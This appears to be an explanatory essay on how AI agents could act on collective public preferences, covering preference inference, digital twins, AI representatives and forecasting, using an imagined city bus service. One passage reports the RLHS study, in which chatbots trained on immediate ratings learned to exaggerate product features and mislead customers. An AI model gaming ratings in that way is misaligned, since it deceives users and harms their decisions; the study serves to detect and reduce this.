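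One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record what justifies it. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. The interviews record considerations such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, while an ordinary survey might collect "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

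The reasons behind people's answers could help an agent apply an item to a new plan. A resident who supports night buses because nobody should have to walk home in the dark would probably be happy with vans, but one who supports them because transport should be public might not be.

But an interview takes far longer than a ten-second vote, and whoever defines what counts as a value has a lot of power over the result. A participant with a firm conviction about abortion could fairly object that "supportive" isn't what they meant. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Klingefjord, a core contributor to their paper, also helped develop the interview method.

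Aviv Ovadya, a co-author of Konya's paper, worries about quick votes for a different reason. In a signed statement in the appendix, he supports the paper's overall aims but objects to some of its language. He thinks "aligning the future with the will of humanity" could suggest that humanity has one coherent set of goals. He also thinks calling the votes a "signal" of that will could suggest that they are sufficient, even if most of them come from a poll without the context that deliberation provides. He adds that talk of winning an AI race may be counterproductive. He is concerned that people who build these systems could follow the wording and lose sight of the purpose.

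The concern applies to OpenAI's study, whose participants answered individually. OpenAI says better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate. A ten-second vote is much weaker evidence of what someone would want after careful thought than a vote at the end of a citizens' assembly.

### Why an agent needs more varied answers than a legislature

Konya and colleagues recommend that a legislature concentrate on stable, widely shared wishes about things laws can change, because it passes only a few laws and expects them to last. An agent may make thousands of small decisions on matters nobody has raised, so for agents they recommend the widest possible range of items, including wishes that are personal, short-lived or disputed.

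Items that almost everyone supports often don't help an agent choose. If 99% of residents agree that buses should be safe and all the timetables are equally safe, the item adds the same amount to every timetable's score. Broad agreement made sense as a test for a chatbot's list of principles, but an agent comparing timetables also needs to know where residents differ.

But when the agent averages votes, an evenly split item has a weight of zero and can't affect any score. Disputed items are useful only if the agent handles them differently, such as by counting only the votes of people on the affected route or referring a divisive plan to human reviewers.

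A single question tends to attract similar answers, so getting varied items takes some planning. Konya and colleagues suggest that a language model could write many questions, predict the answers to each, and keep the questions whose predicted answers differ most. For example, "What would improve evening buses?" might draw answers about waits and fares, while "When did you last feel unsafe on the way home?" might draw answers about dark stops. The model's predictions will probably be worst for concerns that were rare in its training data. An open question at the end of each survey would catch some of these.

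The agent's own decisions can also show what to ask next. If it is considering vans and has no item about sharing a small vehicle with strangers, the city should ask residents about that before the vans replace the buses. Konya and colleagues go much further and imagine an agent with two "heads", one constantly asking people what they want and the other acting on the answers. Such an agent would also have constant opportunities to influence the answers.

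Votes go out of date at different speeds. Konya and colleagues contrast "Killing humans is bad", which people support across generations, with "fracking should be illegal", where opinion changes with events and knowledge. A company can revise a rulebook from time to time, as OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes, but an agent that acts every day needs more current information. Asking about all 200 items every month would take about 400 hours of residents' time a year. If the city asked monthly about the 20 items most likely to change and yearly about the other 180, this would fall to 70 hours. The city would still need a way to ask sooner when something changes unexpectedly, such as when the hospital moves the end of its late shift.

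## Can a model answer for people who were not asked?

A resident of the bus city who votes on 20 of the 200 items leaves 180 blank, and the agent may face a decision that none of the items mentions. A model can supply the missing answers in two ways. Preference inference fills in the blanks, mostly from the votes already in the table. An AI representative is a language model that speaks or votes for a particular person based on what that person has said, so it can also respond to questions that come up later.

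A model's answer for a person can be wrong. Even when most answers in a large set are right, together they can misstate what the group wants. A correct prediction is still not something the person said, so it matters whether they agreed to let a model answer for them. Most tests check only individual answers, so their results are a poor guide to the group's view and don't show whether people consented.

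### Predicting a missing vote

Suppose four residents have voted as follows, with 1 for support and −1 for opposition, and Dev hasn't seen the item about vans:

| Resident | The last bus should leave later | Stops need better lights | Fares should fall even if buses run less often | Vans should run after midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
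| Dev | 1 | 1 | −1 | ? |

The simplest method uses the item's average. Only one of the three people who voted on the vans supports them, so the average is −0.33 and the method predicts that Dev is mildly opposed. Another method looks for people who vote like Dev. Amira agrees with him on all three items they share, Ben on one and Carla on none, so this method copies Amira's vote and predicts support. A third method uses software to compare the wording of the items. The van item is closest in meaning to the item about a later bus, which Dev supported, so this method also predicts support.

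Polis fills in missing votes with the item's average before it sorts participants into opinion groups, as Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues explain in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026). This leaves the item's overall support unchanged but makes groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 5% of residents work at night, and 90% of them want a later bus, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall support is then 42.5%. If only one in ten residents in each group has voted and the average fills in the rest, night workers' support appears to be 47% and everyone else's 42%. The gap between the groups appears to be about 5 points when it is actually 50.

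Remesh combines votes with the text of the items. Its method gives each person and each item a short list of numbers, called latent factors, and multiplies the two lists together to get the probability of support:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·v))

Here u is the person's list and v is the item's. Suppose each list has two numbers, one that happens to reflect late services and one low costs. If Dev's list is (2, −1) and the list for the vans is (1, 0.5), then u·v = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability that Dev supports the vans is 82%. The software finds Dev's numbers by adjusting them until the formula fits the votes he cast. It calculates the item's numbers from a language model's representation of its text.

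With a model that reads the text, an agent can make a prediction as soon as a resident submits a new item. Nobody has voted on the item yet, so there is no average to use and no similar voter to copy.

### Do a few votes per person suffice?

If the method works well enough, the city wouldn't need more votes from each person as the consultation grows. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) made this claim when it introduced STUMP, the model that Remesh's approach is built on. The paper measures data efficiency as NK/n, the number of cells in the table for each vote collected, where N is the number of people, K the number of items and n the number of votes.

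Suppose ten votes per person are always enough and everyone submits one item, so K = N and n = 10N. Data efficiency is then N²/(10N), or N/10. With 600 people, each vote fills 60 cells, and with 60,000 people, it fills 6,000. Voting, the most tedious part of a large consultation, would take each participant under two minutes.

A model could plausibly predict how people would vote on items they weren't asked about, because opinions on different items tend to be correlated. If people differ mainly along a handful of dimensions, a few votes are enough to place someone on each of them, however many items there are. Prediction works less well for people whose opinions don't follow the pattern. For example, a nurse who votes like other night workers on everything else may oppose a later bus because it would stop under her bedroom window, and no number of votes on other items would reveal this.

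The claim also concerns how many votes are needed, and gives little indication of how good the resulting predictions are. According to Lequeu and colleagues, the 2022 study found no improvement in accuracy beyond five votes per person. Five votes may be enough, or ordinary accuracy may be too crude a measure to show the improvement. If 85% of all votes are in favour, a model that always predicts support is right 85% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for supporting and opposing votes, is only 50%.

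Lequeu and colleagues repeated the test on three consultations, giving the models 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of each participant's available votes. Balanced accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served demographic group both kept improving with more votes. So the fixed number looks too optimistic, at least if the city cares about predicting the less common votes. Konya's stake in Remesh is another reason to give weight to this outside test.

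### How correct votes can add up to a wrong result

Lequeu and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly predicts 75% of held-out votes (real votes the researchers hid from it), but its predictions put a proposal's approval at 40% instead of the actual 80%. This could happen with 20 held-out votes, ten on each of two proposals. Eight of the ten voters on the first proposal support it, but the model predicts that four of those eight oppose it. It makes one mistake on the second proposal, so it gets 15 of the 20 votes right. The four errors on the first proposal don't cancel out because they all lower its predicted approval.

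In the bus city, an error of this size would change what the agent does. If 80% of residents want night workers to be able to get home and 20% oppose it, the item has a weight of 0.6, the vans score 0.50, and cutting the night routes scores 0.26. At 40% approval, the weight is −0.2, the vans score 0.02, and cutting the night routes scores 0.90, because the software counts leaving night workers stranded as a benefit. Even a fall from 80% to 71% would be enough to put cutting the routes ahead.

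To see how inference behaves on real votes, Lequeu and colleagues compared several methods on 14 consultations. Ten came from Polis and Remesh. The other four, which they published as a new dataset, came from the platform Make.org and have 89,497 participants and 1.24 million votes between them:

| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Votes | Share of table filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation (German) | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 62% |
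| Healthcare (French) | 25,058 | 1,331 | 226,010 | 0.7% |
| Foreign digital interference (French) | 8,968 | 559 | 103,671 | 2% |
| Future of Europe (22 languages) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.4% |

In the European consultation, a completed table would contain about 265 predicted votes for every real one.

The researchers trained each method on 70% of the votes, used 15% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 15%. Besides balanced accuracy, they measured how well the completed table preserved three features of public opinion.

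For approval rates, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval from the real votes on each statement and checked whether the approval rate in the completed table fell inside it. Perfect predictions should pass for about 95% of statements. For consensus, they found the largest gap between any group's predicted and actual approval of each statement, then averaged these gaps over statements. For community stability, they clustered participants by their votes, repeated this with the completed table, and measured the agreement between the two sets of clusters on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match.

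| Method | How it predicts | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Uses people with similar votes, or items that attract similar votes | High balanced accuracy and the best community stability (22.9), but the worst results on most other measures |
| Nearest text | Copies the person's vote on the most similar item | Did well on approval rates and consensus, with limited accuracy and the worst community stability |
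| Factorization machine | Learns latent factors from votes alone | Smallest consensus gap (21.7 points) |
| STUMP | Learns latent factors from votes and text | Nearly the best accuracy and the best compromise overall |
| Graph neural network (SBGCL) | Learns from the network of who voted on what | Highest balanced accuracy, but fifth on approval rates and community stability and sixth on consensus |
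| Language model (Qwen3-8B) | Reads a person's votes and answers yes or no | Tested on only three consultations because the largest would need about 250 million predictions |

A method's balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in how well it preserved approval rates. The figure was 13% to 14% for consensus between political groups and for community stability. No method reached 95% on approval rates in any of the consultations. More votes per person reduced the consensus gap but hardly changed the results for approval rates and community stability. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that several of the problems come from the methods themselves and would remain if people voted more.

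Part of the distortion may arise because each method had to fill every cell with a yes or a no. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 1,000 residents has a 60% chance of supporting an item. Its best guess for each resident is yes, so the completed table shows 100% approval, although the model's probabilities imply 60%. The city could avoid this by averaging the probabilities, since it needs only the average to set an item's weight. But this would help only if the probabilities were accurate.

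The consensus gap of 21.7 points is also less certain than it looks. It is an average over the three consultations with demographic information, and in two of them each statement had only about six votes, of which roughly one was held out. Lequeu and colleagues left out ineligible statements, but a group's approval of the others could still depend on a few votes, so one wrong prediction would change it a lot. The test of approval rates assumes that the people who voted on a statement were a random sample of participants. If they weren't, a model that correctly adjusted for this would fail the test.

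Even with these doubts, the results are a good reason to calculate the weights from real votes. An item with 80% approval and 60 votes has a margin of error of about ten points, which is also enough to reverse the order of the two plans, but the margin shrinks predictably as more people vote. Inference is more useful for noticing that a small group may disagree with everyone else, so that the city can ask some of the people in that group.

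### How well a language model can imitate one person

An AI representative needs to answer questions about new proposals as well as predict votes on a list of items. If the agent thinks of a new plan at 23:10, it could ask the nurse's representative about it while the nurse is still at work. Researchers use "digital twins" to study whether such replies resemble the real person's. They give a language model one person's earlier answers or an interview transcript, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with that person's.

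The most encouraging result comes from a study by Park and colleagues, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes. The study scored each twin by dividing its accuracy by the person's own consistency when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers and the twin matched 69%, the twin would score 0.86. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, twins scored 0.83 when given only an interview and 0.86 when also given survey answers. A model given only demographics scored 0.74. On economic games, the twins scored 0.66.

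Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that Park's data aren't public and that it's unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They gave each participant's digital twin that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

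Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale. They also calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is high when the twins of people with high answers give high answers too:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
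| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The earlier answers made almost no difference to accuracy once the model had the demographics, but they did help it tell people apart. Suppose two similar people would answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one also given their earlier answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and no other model or setting that Peng and colleagues tried raised it above 0.232.

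The difference from Park's results may come from the questions. A long interview about someone's life would cover many of the topics in a general social survey, while Peng and colleagues deliberately included new material. An agent that asks about an unfamiliar plan is closer to the situation in Peng and colleagues' study.

Twins weren't especially accurate on averages either. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error expected from asking ten people. A city that wants to know the average opinion of vans could therefore expect similar accuracy from asking ten residents instead of using twins.

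The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers showed more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than those of the people they stood for, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. If the city asked twins about plan D, which tracks residents' phones, their answers might well understate residents' objections. The answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so an item that sharply divides residents could look mildly popular or mildly unpopular.

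Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used newer models and a long-running panel of Dutch households. For each prediction task, they took 500 people, built personas from their answers before 2023, and had the models predict their later answers. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers in the main task. The best persona matched about 53.6%, using Gemini 3 Flash and the person's earlier answers most related to each new question.

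The overall distribution of answers improved much more, with its distance from the real distribution falling from 0.53 to 0.30 (0 means identical). But when Jia and colleagues sorted people into clusters by their answers, the simulated clusters bore almost no relation to the real ones. The best persona setting scored 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match, and the others were close to chance. A model that gets the averages right may therefore still predict individuals poorly and miss which opinions go together. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where models often achieved a low average error by staying close to what is typical of the population.

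Whether models are less accurate for minorities depends on what counts as a minority. Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across gender, age and type of household. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. These findings are compatible because the two studies looked mostly at different characteristics. Both studies also suggest that accuracy is lower for people with unusual opinions. In the Dutch panel, accuracy was lowest for people with rare patterns of answers and for questions on which people disagreed most.

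That is a serious limitation for the city, because an agent choosing between timetables needs to know where residents differ, and models are worst at predicting those answers.

### Letting representatives take part in a discussion

Even an imperfect representative could be better than having no say. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested what people think of being represented by a model. In their preregistered study, 746 American participants divided a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy.

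Each participant tried three processes. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an AI representative interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own, using four mock interviews to represent the other members of the public.

Participants liked direct discussion best and the single AI least. On a standard satisfaction questionnaire, the representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a procedural fairness scale, they closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

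The 68% depends on the questionnaire. When participants compared the three processes side by side, they gave direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1, so the representatives closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On satisfaction ratings during the discussions, they closed about 40%. "Direct" participation involved no other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare the representatives with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly, but none of the participants had tried the human discussion.

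These results show that people found the process acceptable, but not that it produced the budget they would have reached themselves. Participants generally agreed that their representative had described their opinions accurately. Others complained of having no agency, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

The complaint fits the results of 5,947 simulated discussions in which representatives spoke for invented people. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each person wanted, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for an identical budget. They randomly varied the instructions to the representatives. Representatives had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they stated their person's preferences in numbers or spoke later in each round. Telling them to be more analytical had no clear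 effect. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

When the experiment was repeated with only Google's Gemini models, final budgets scored 75.0 on average for people with a representative in the discussion. Other groups' budgets on the same topic scored 68.8 for them, so having a representative added about 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4. Going from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1. If these two effects add up, a talkative and stubborn representative would gain about 6.5 points over a brief and cooperative one, about as much as a person gains by having a representative at all.

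People would have a reason to use such instructions. In the human study, participants with less cooperative representatives liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion. But if everyone used these instructions, the discussions would get longer and nobody would gain much. The agent could avoid some of this by letting representatives only vote on items, with one vote each, but it would then lose whatever the discussion added, including any change of mind. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when a representative took part for them.

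Representatives can also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had them write plain-language rules for governing groups of AI agents, but every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the representatives already agreed. In 69% of cases, the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in a policy written by a group they hadn't belonged to. The researchers switched to budgets because a budget forces a choice.

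Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, shows a similar tendency outside the laboratory (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). An agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it can use to write opinions and rank proposed statements in later discussions while the user is away. Opinions in the same discussion were more alike when agents wrote from their notes alone (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

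Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and the people interviewed may have differed from the others in other ways. But longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the models. A city that counted such opinions could mistake agreement produced by one model for public consensus.

Low and colleagues also report that Habermolt's method of choosing a joint statement was the most representative of the ten they compared. Two language models, rather than users, judged this by reading each agent's notes and opinion and deciding whether a given statement represented them better than a simple baseline did. Over ten discussions, Habermolt's statements won 62% of clear verdicts with one judge and 93% with the other. The judges disagreed even more about another method, whose statements won 26% with one and 87% with the other. Because the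 judges' results differ so much, they can't establish that users would recognize the statements as their own.

### Did the person agree to it?

Consent varies widely between these methods. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues gave an interview on the topic and knew that a representative would use it. Habermolt's users choose how often their agent joins new discussions, but the agent chooses which ones, and users may not know about most of them. In the European consultation, someone who cast 16 votes, about the average, would have some 4,350 more votes predicted for them in a completed table. Taking part doesn't obviously mean agreeing to that. People whose old survey data is used to build a digital twin may never have agreed to be represented.

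Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and emails them weekly about an action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues cannot tell them from users who never looked. When a user corrects the agent's notes, the correction affects future opinions but not earlier ones on similar topics. The user has to fix those by hand, which takes more work as the agent does more.

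A right to correct mistakes is therefore a weak substitute for permission in advance. The nurse could let her representative answer questions about routes and waiting times but keep questions about fares or phone tracking for herself. She might also want the permission to expire after a few months, since her shifts and opinions can change.

The city should record which votes people cast and which a model supplied. It could then score each plan with and without the supplied votes. If leaving them out changes the winner, the agent would be acting on preferences that no resident has expressed, and the city should ask more residents before going ahead.

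## How well can the impact of an action be predicted?

Even if every resident voted on every item, someone would still have to predict what each timetable would do before the city could choose one. The difficulty depends on the kind of impact. For example, it is much easier to predict which page will open after a click than whether nurses will trust a van they have to book.

### Methods of prediction

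The quickest method is to ask a language model what an action would lead to, as Konya and colleagues do. They allow the predicting model to be different from the one that runs the agent, which guards against slanted descriptions by the agent.

AI forecasting systems answer the same kind of question but do research first. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system started three helper models and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it put the chance at 7% for the United States. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of vaccine research had failed, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

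A prediction has to be about as precise as "80% of night workers will get home within 40 minutes" for anyone to check it later. "Night workers will get home more easily" is so vague that it could hardly turn out to be false.

Konya and colleagues also mention asking the model about the consequences of each consequence, which produces a chain. The vans might lead the hospital to end its late shift at midnight, and the new shift might leave nurses waiting for vans that stop running at half past eleven. A chain becomes less likely with each uncertain link. If each of three links has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 51% chance. A story with more links often sounds more convincing, so it is safer to estimate each link separately and multiply the probabilities.

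A world model is a program that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. The city could train one on records of trips, weather and delays, then use it to simulate a thousand evenings under each timetable. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, looking one step ahead takes little computation but misses later effects, and the computation needed to look further grows exponentially. With five possible actions at every step, looking one step ahead takes five predictions and looking four steps ahead takes 780.

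An agent can also simulate the people whom an action would affect. For example, a model can play a nurse who finishes work at 23:15, read about the vans, and predict whether she would book one, drive or walk. Whether she approves of the vans is a separate question, since people can approve of a service and never use it. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested predicted individual answers poorly, so a city would want to compare simulated bookings with real ones before relying on the simulation.

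Forecasters can pool their predictions, usually by taking the median. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in a spring 2026 tournament. A score of 0 meant that the bots were as accurate as the professionals, and a negative score meant that they were less accurate. The top bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Teams of thirty or more did clearly worse, probably because they included weaker bots.

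Pooling forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much a model adds to existing forecasts. It also warns that its improvements concern the accuracy of the probabilities, not the quality of the decisions people base on them.

### Why forecasts about decisions are hard to check

The city can check a forecast of what the vans would do only if it runs them, whereas anyone can check a snow forecast by waiting for the day. Suppose the agent predicts the effects of 100 plans each month and carries out one. After a year, the city has 1,200 predictions and 12 outcomes, all from plans that looked unusually good.

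Even observed outcomes can be a misleading guide to what an action will cause. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast: the probability of an outcome, P(Y); its probability in the cases where X happens, P(Y | X); and its probability if someone makes X happen, P(Y | do(X)). An agent needs the third, but past records mostly show the second.

Suppose the city already runs vans on some nights, mainly when it snows:

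| Weather | Share of nights | How often vans run | Home on time with vans | Home on time with buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Clear | 80% | 10% | 95% | 90% |

Vans get more night workers home on time than buses do in both good and bad weather, but the city uses the vans on nights with bad weather. As a result, 64% of night workers get home on time on nights with vans, compared with 88% on nights with buses. A forecaster who looked only at these two figures would advise the city to drop the vans, even though 86% of night workers would get home on time if vans ran every night, compared with 78% if buses did.

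A forecaster who knows about the snow can correct for it by comparing cases with similar snow conditions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that AI systems could do this for many factors at once. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but easy for a machine. According to the article, at least one company tries something like this, but no studies show how well it works. The correction fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

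According to the same article, the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. This is a second-hand account of an older test, but it is a reason not to assume that success in ordinary forecasting carries over to predicting the effects of an agent's choices.

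FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* claims that its system can give causal answers when four conditions hold: there is a single decision-maker, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. Under these conditions, the forecaster should learn little from the decision. The company sells forecasts, so independent tests would be more convincing. The bus agent could meet the first three conditions, but a timetable is easy to reverse, so the timetables that stay in force will tend to be the ones that went well.

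When the city can tolerate either plan, a more reliable option is to toss a coin each evening to choose between vans and buses. Snow would then be equally likely under both, so a simple comparison of the plans would be right on average. However, the city would use the worse plan on about half the evenings, and it would be wrong to test a plan this way if it might leave people stranded in the cold.

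Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using the strategy game Freeciv. They save a game, make one change, such as giving a civilization 500 gold or a new form of government, and continue playing. Models read a report on the game and forecast what will happen after the change. For all nine models in the pilots, mentioning the change in the prompt brought the forecasts only slightly closer to what happened in the altered game, by 0.013 to 0.062 on average.

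A separate check, which is harder to interpret, used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Mentioning the change of government raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.169 to 0.360, while a condition with no content barely changed it. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself, but the response more than doubled the error, which would not help an agent. These pilots are best read as demonstrations, which is how Lee and colleagues describe them.

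### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division of labour more than two decades ago, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Under futarchy, as he called it, voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government adopts a policy if market prices indicate that it would help.

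In the bus city, residents could vote to measure success by the share of night workers who get home within 40 minutes. The city would then open two markets in a contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of that share. Bets in one market count only if the city chooses vans, and bets in the other count only if it chooses buses. If the contract trades at 86 cents in the van market and 78 cents in the bus market, the city runs the vans and refunds the bets in the bus market.

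Markets differ from Konya and colleagues' method mainly in who corrects a bad prediction. Anyone who thinks a market price is wrong can profit by betting against it, while a model's prediction has no such check unless the city sets one up, for example by paying people to find errors.

But markets have the same problem as conditional forecasts. If traders suspect that officials will choose vans only when they know a hard winter is coming, the price in the van market will fall even if vans are the better plan. Each market also needs traders willing to tie up money in bets that may be refunded, and a city could perhaps find enough of them for two plans, but not for 3.5 billion timetables.

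AI forecasters make it more practical to predict the impact of actions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a forecast from human experts can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At those prices, forecasts for 100 plans would cost a few hundred dollars with the system, compared with about a million dollars with human experts.

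### Immediate effects in software

For an agent that works on a computer, predicting what the screen will show next is often enough. *R-WoM* (2025) explains that this is useful because many actions are irreversible or hard to undo, so the agent can't learn by trying everything. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that is about to click "Purchase". A model first predicts the page that would follow, and if that page shows an unexpected charge, the agent can change its plan before buying anything.

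In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), an agent proposes several actions, and a world model predicts the result of each, one step ahead. A judge model then gives each predicted result a confidence rating and a reason. If all the ratings are low, the reasons go back to the agent, which proposes new actions. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) extends the idea to whole plans. It simulates a series of calls to outside software and revises the plan before making any of the calls.

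A good world model helps only if the agent uses it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents decide at each step whether to simulate an action or carry it out, and concluded that current agents fail to use the world model effectively to look ahead.

These systems also predict only what happens inside the software. A world model could correctly predict that a page will say "200 jobs deleted" without predicting that another team needed those jobs. Most of the items that residents vote on concern effects that never appear on the agent's screen.

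### Effects on a user

A chatbot's advice can please someone at first and harm them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that helped people choose products, restaurants or courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The chatbot might tell a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that one had it when it didn't.

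Liang and colleagues measured how well each purchase turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

The first chatbots were trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the purchases turned out worse because the chatbots had learned to exaggerate. Other chatbots were then trained with a method called hindsight simulation. After the simulated customer made a choice, a language model simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out whether the television really had 8K resolution, and only then was the rating given. In the main experiments, the same language model also played the customers and gave the ratings during training.

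To see whether the difference held with people, Liang and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

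The two chatbots pleased people equally at first, so immediate ratings alone wouldn't have revealed that one of them was misleading its users.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation can help even when the simulation is inaccurate. If the simulating model never sees the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the prediction. The bus city could use the same safeguard by having the model that predicts a plan's impact work from the timetable and the city's data, without reading the agent's argument for the plan.

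The study is good evidence that people judge better once they know the consequences, but much weaker evidence that a model can predict them, because the outcomes were easy to determine. A table listed the features of every television, and people in the study learned the true answer. No one can look up how residents will feel about vans after a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when effects unfold over several stages.

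### Effects on behaviour

Predicting what people will do is harder, even for experts. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a field trial with about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, using methods such as reminders and small rewards. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%, and only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

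Language models later seemed to do much better. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. A survey experiment typically shows people a text and asks for their opinion a moment later. The gym trial measured whether people went to the gym for a month. A bus agent's prediction task is closer to the gym trial, since the vans are useful only if people change how they travel.

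Predicted effects can also be the wrong size even when the correlation is high. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect. This wouldn't change how an agent ranks plans by a single effect. But if the agent has to weigh a shorter wait against a higher fare, doubling the predicted effect on waits could change its choice.

Expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined forecasts of a randomized trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. It would therefore be worth comparing the accuracy of transport planners and good generalist forecasters before deciding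 whose predictions about a new timetable to trust.

### World events

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting news events. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's team of bots scored −20.03 against its professionals. In spring 2026, the bot team scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

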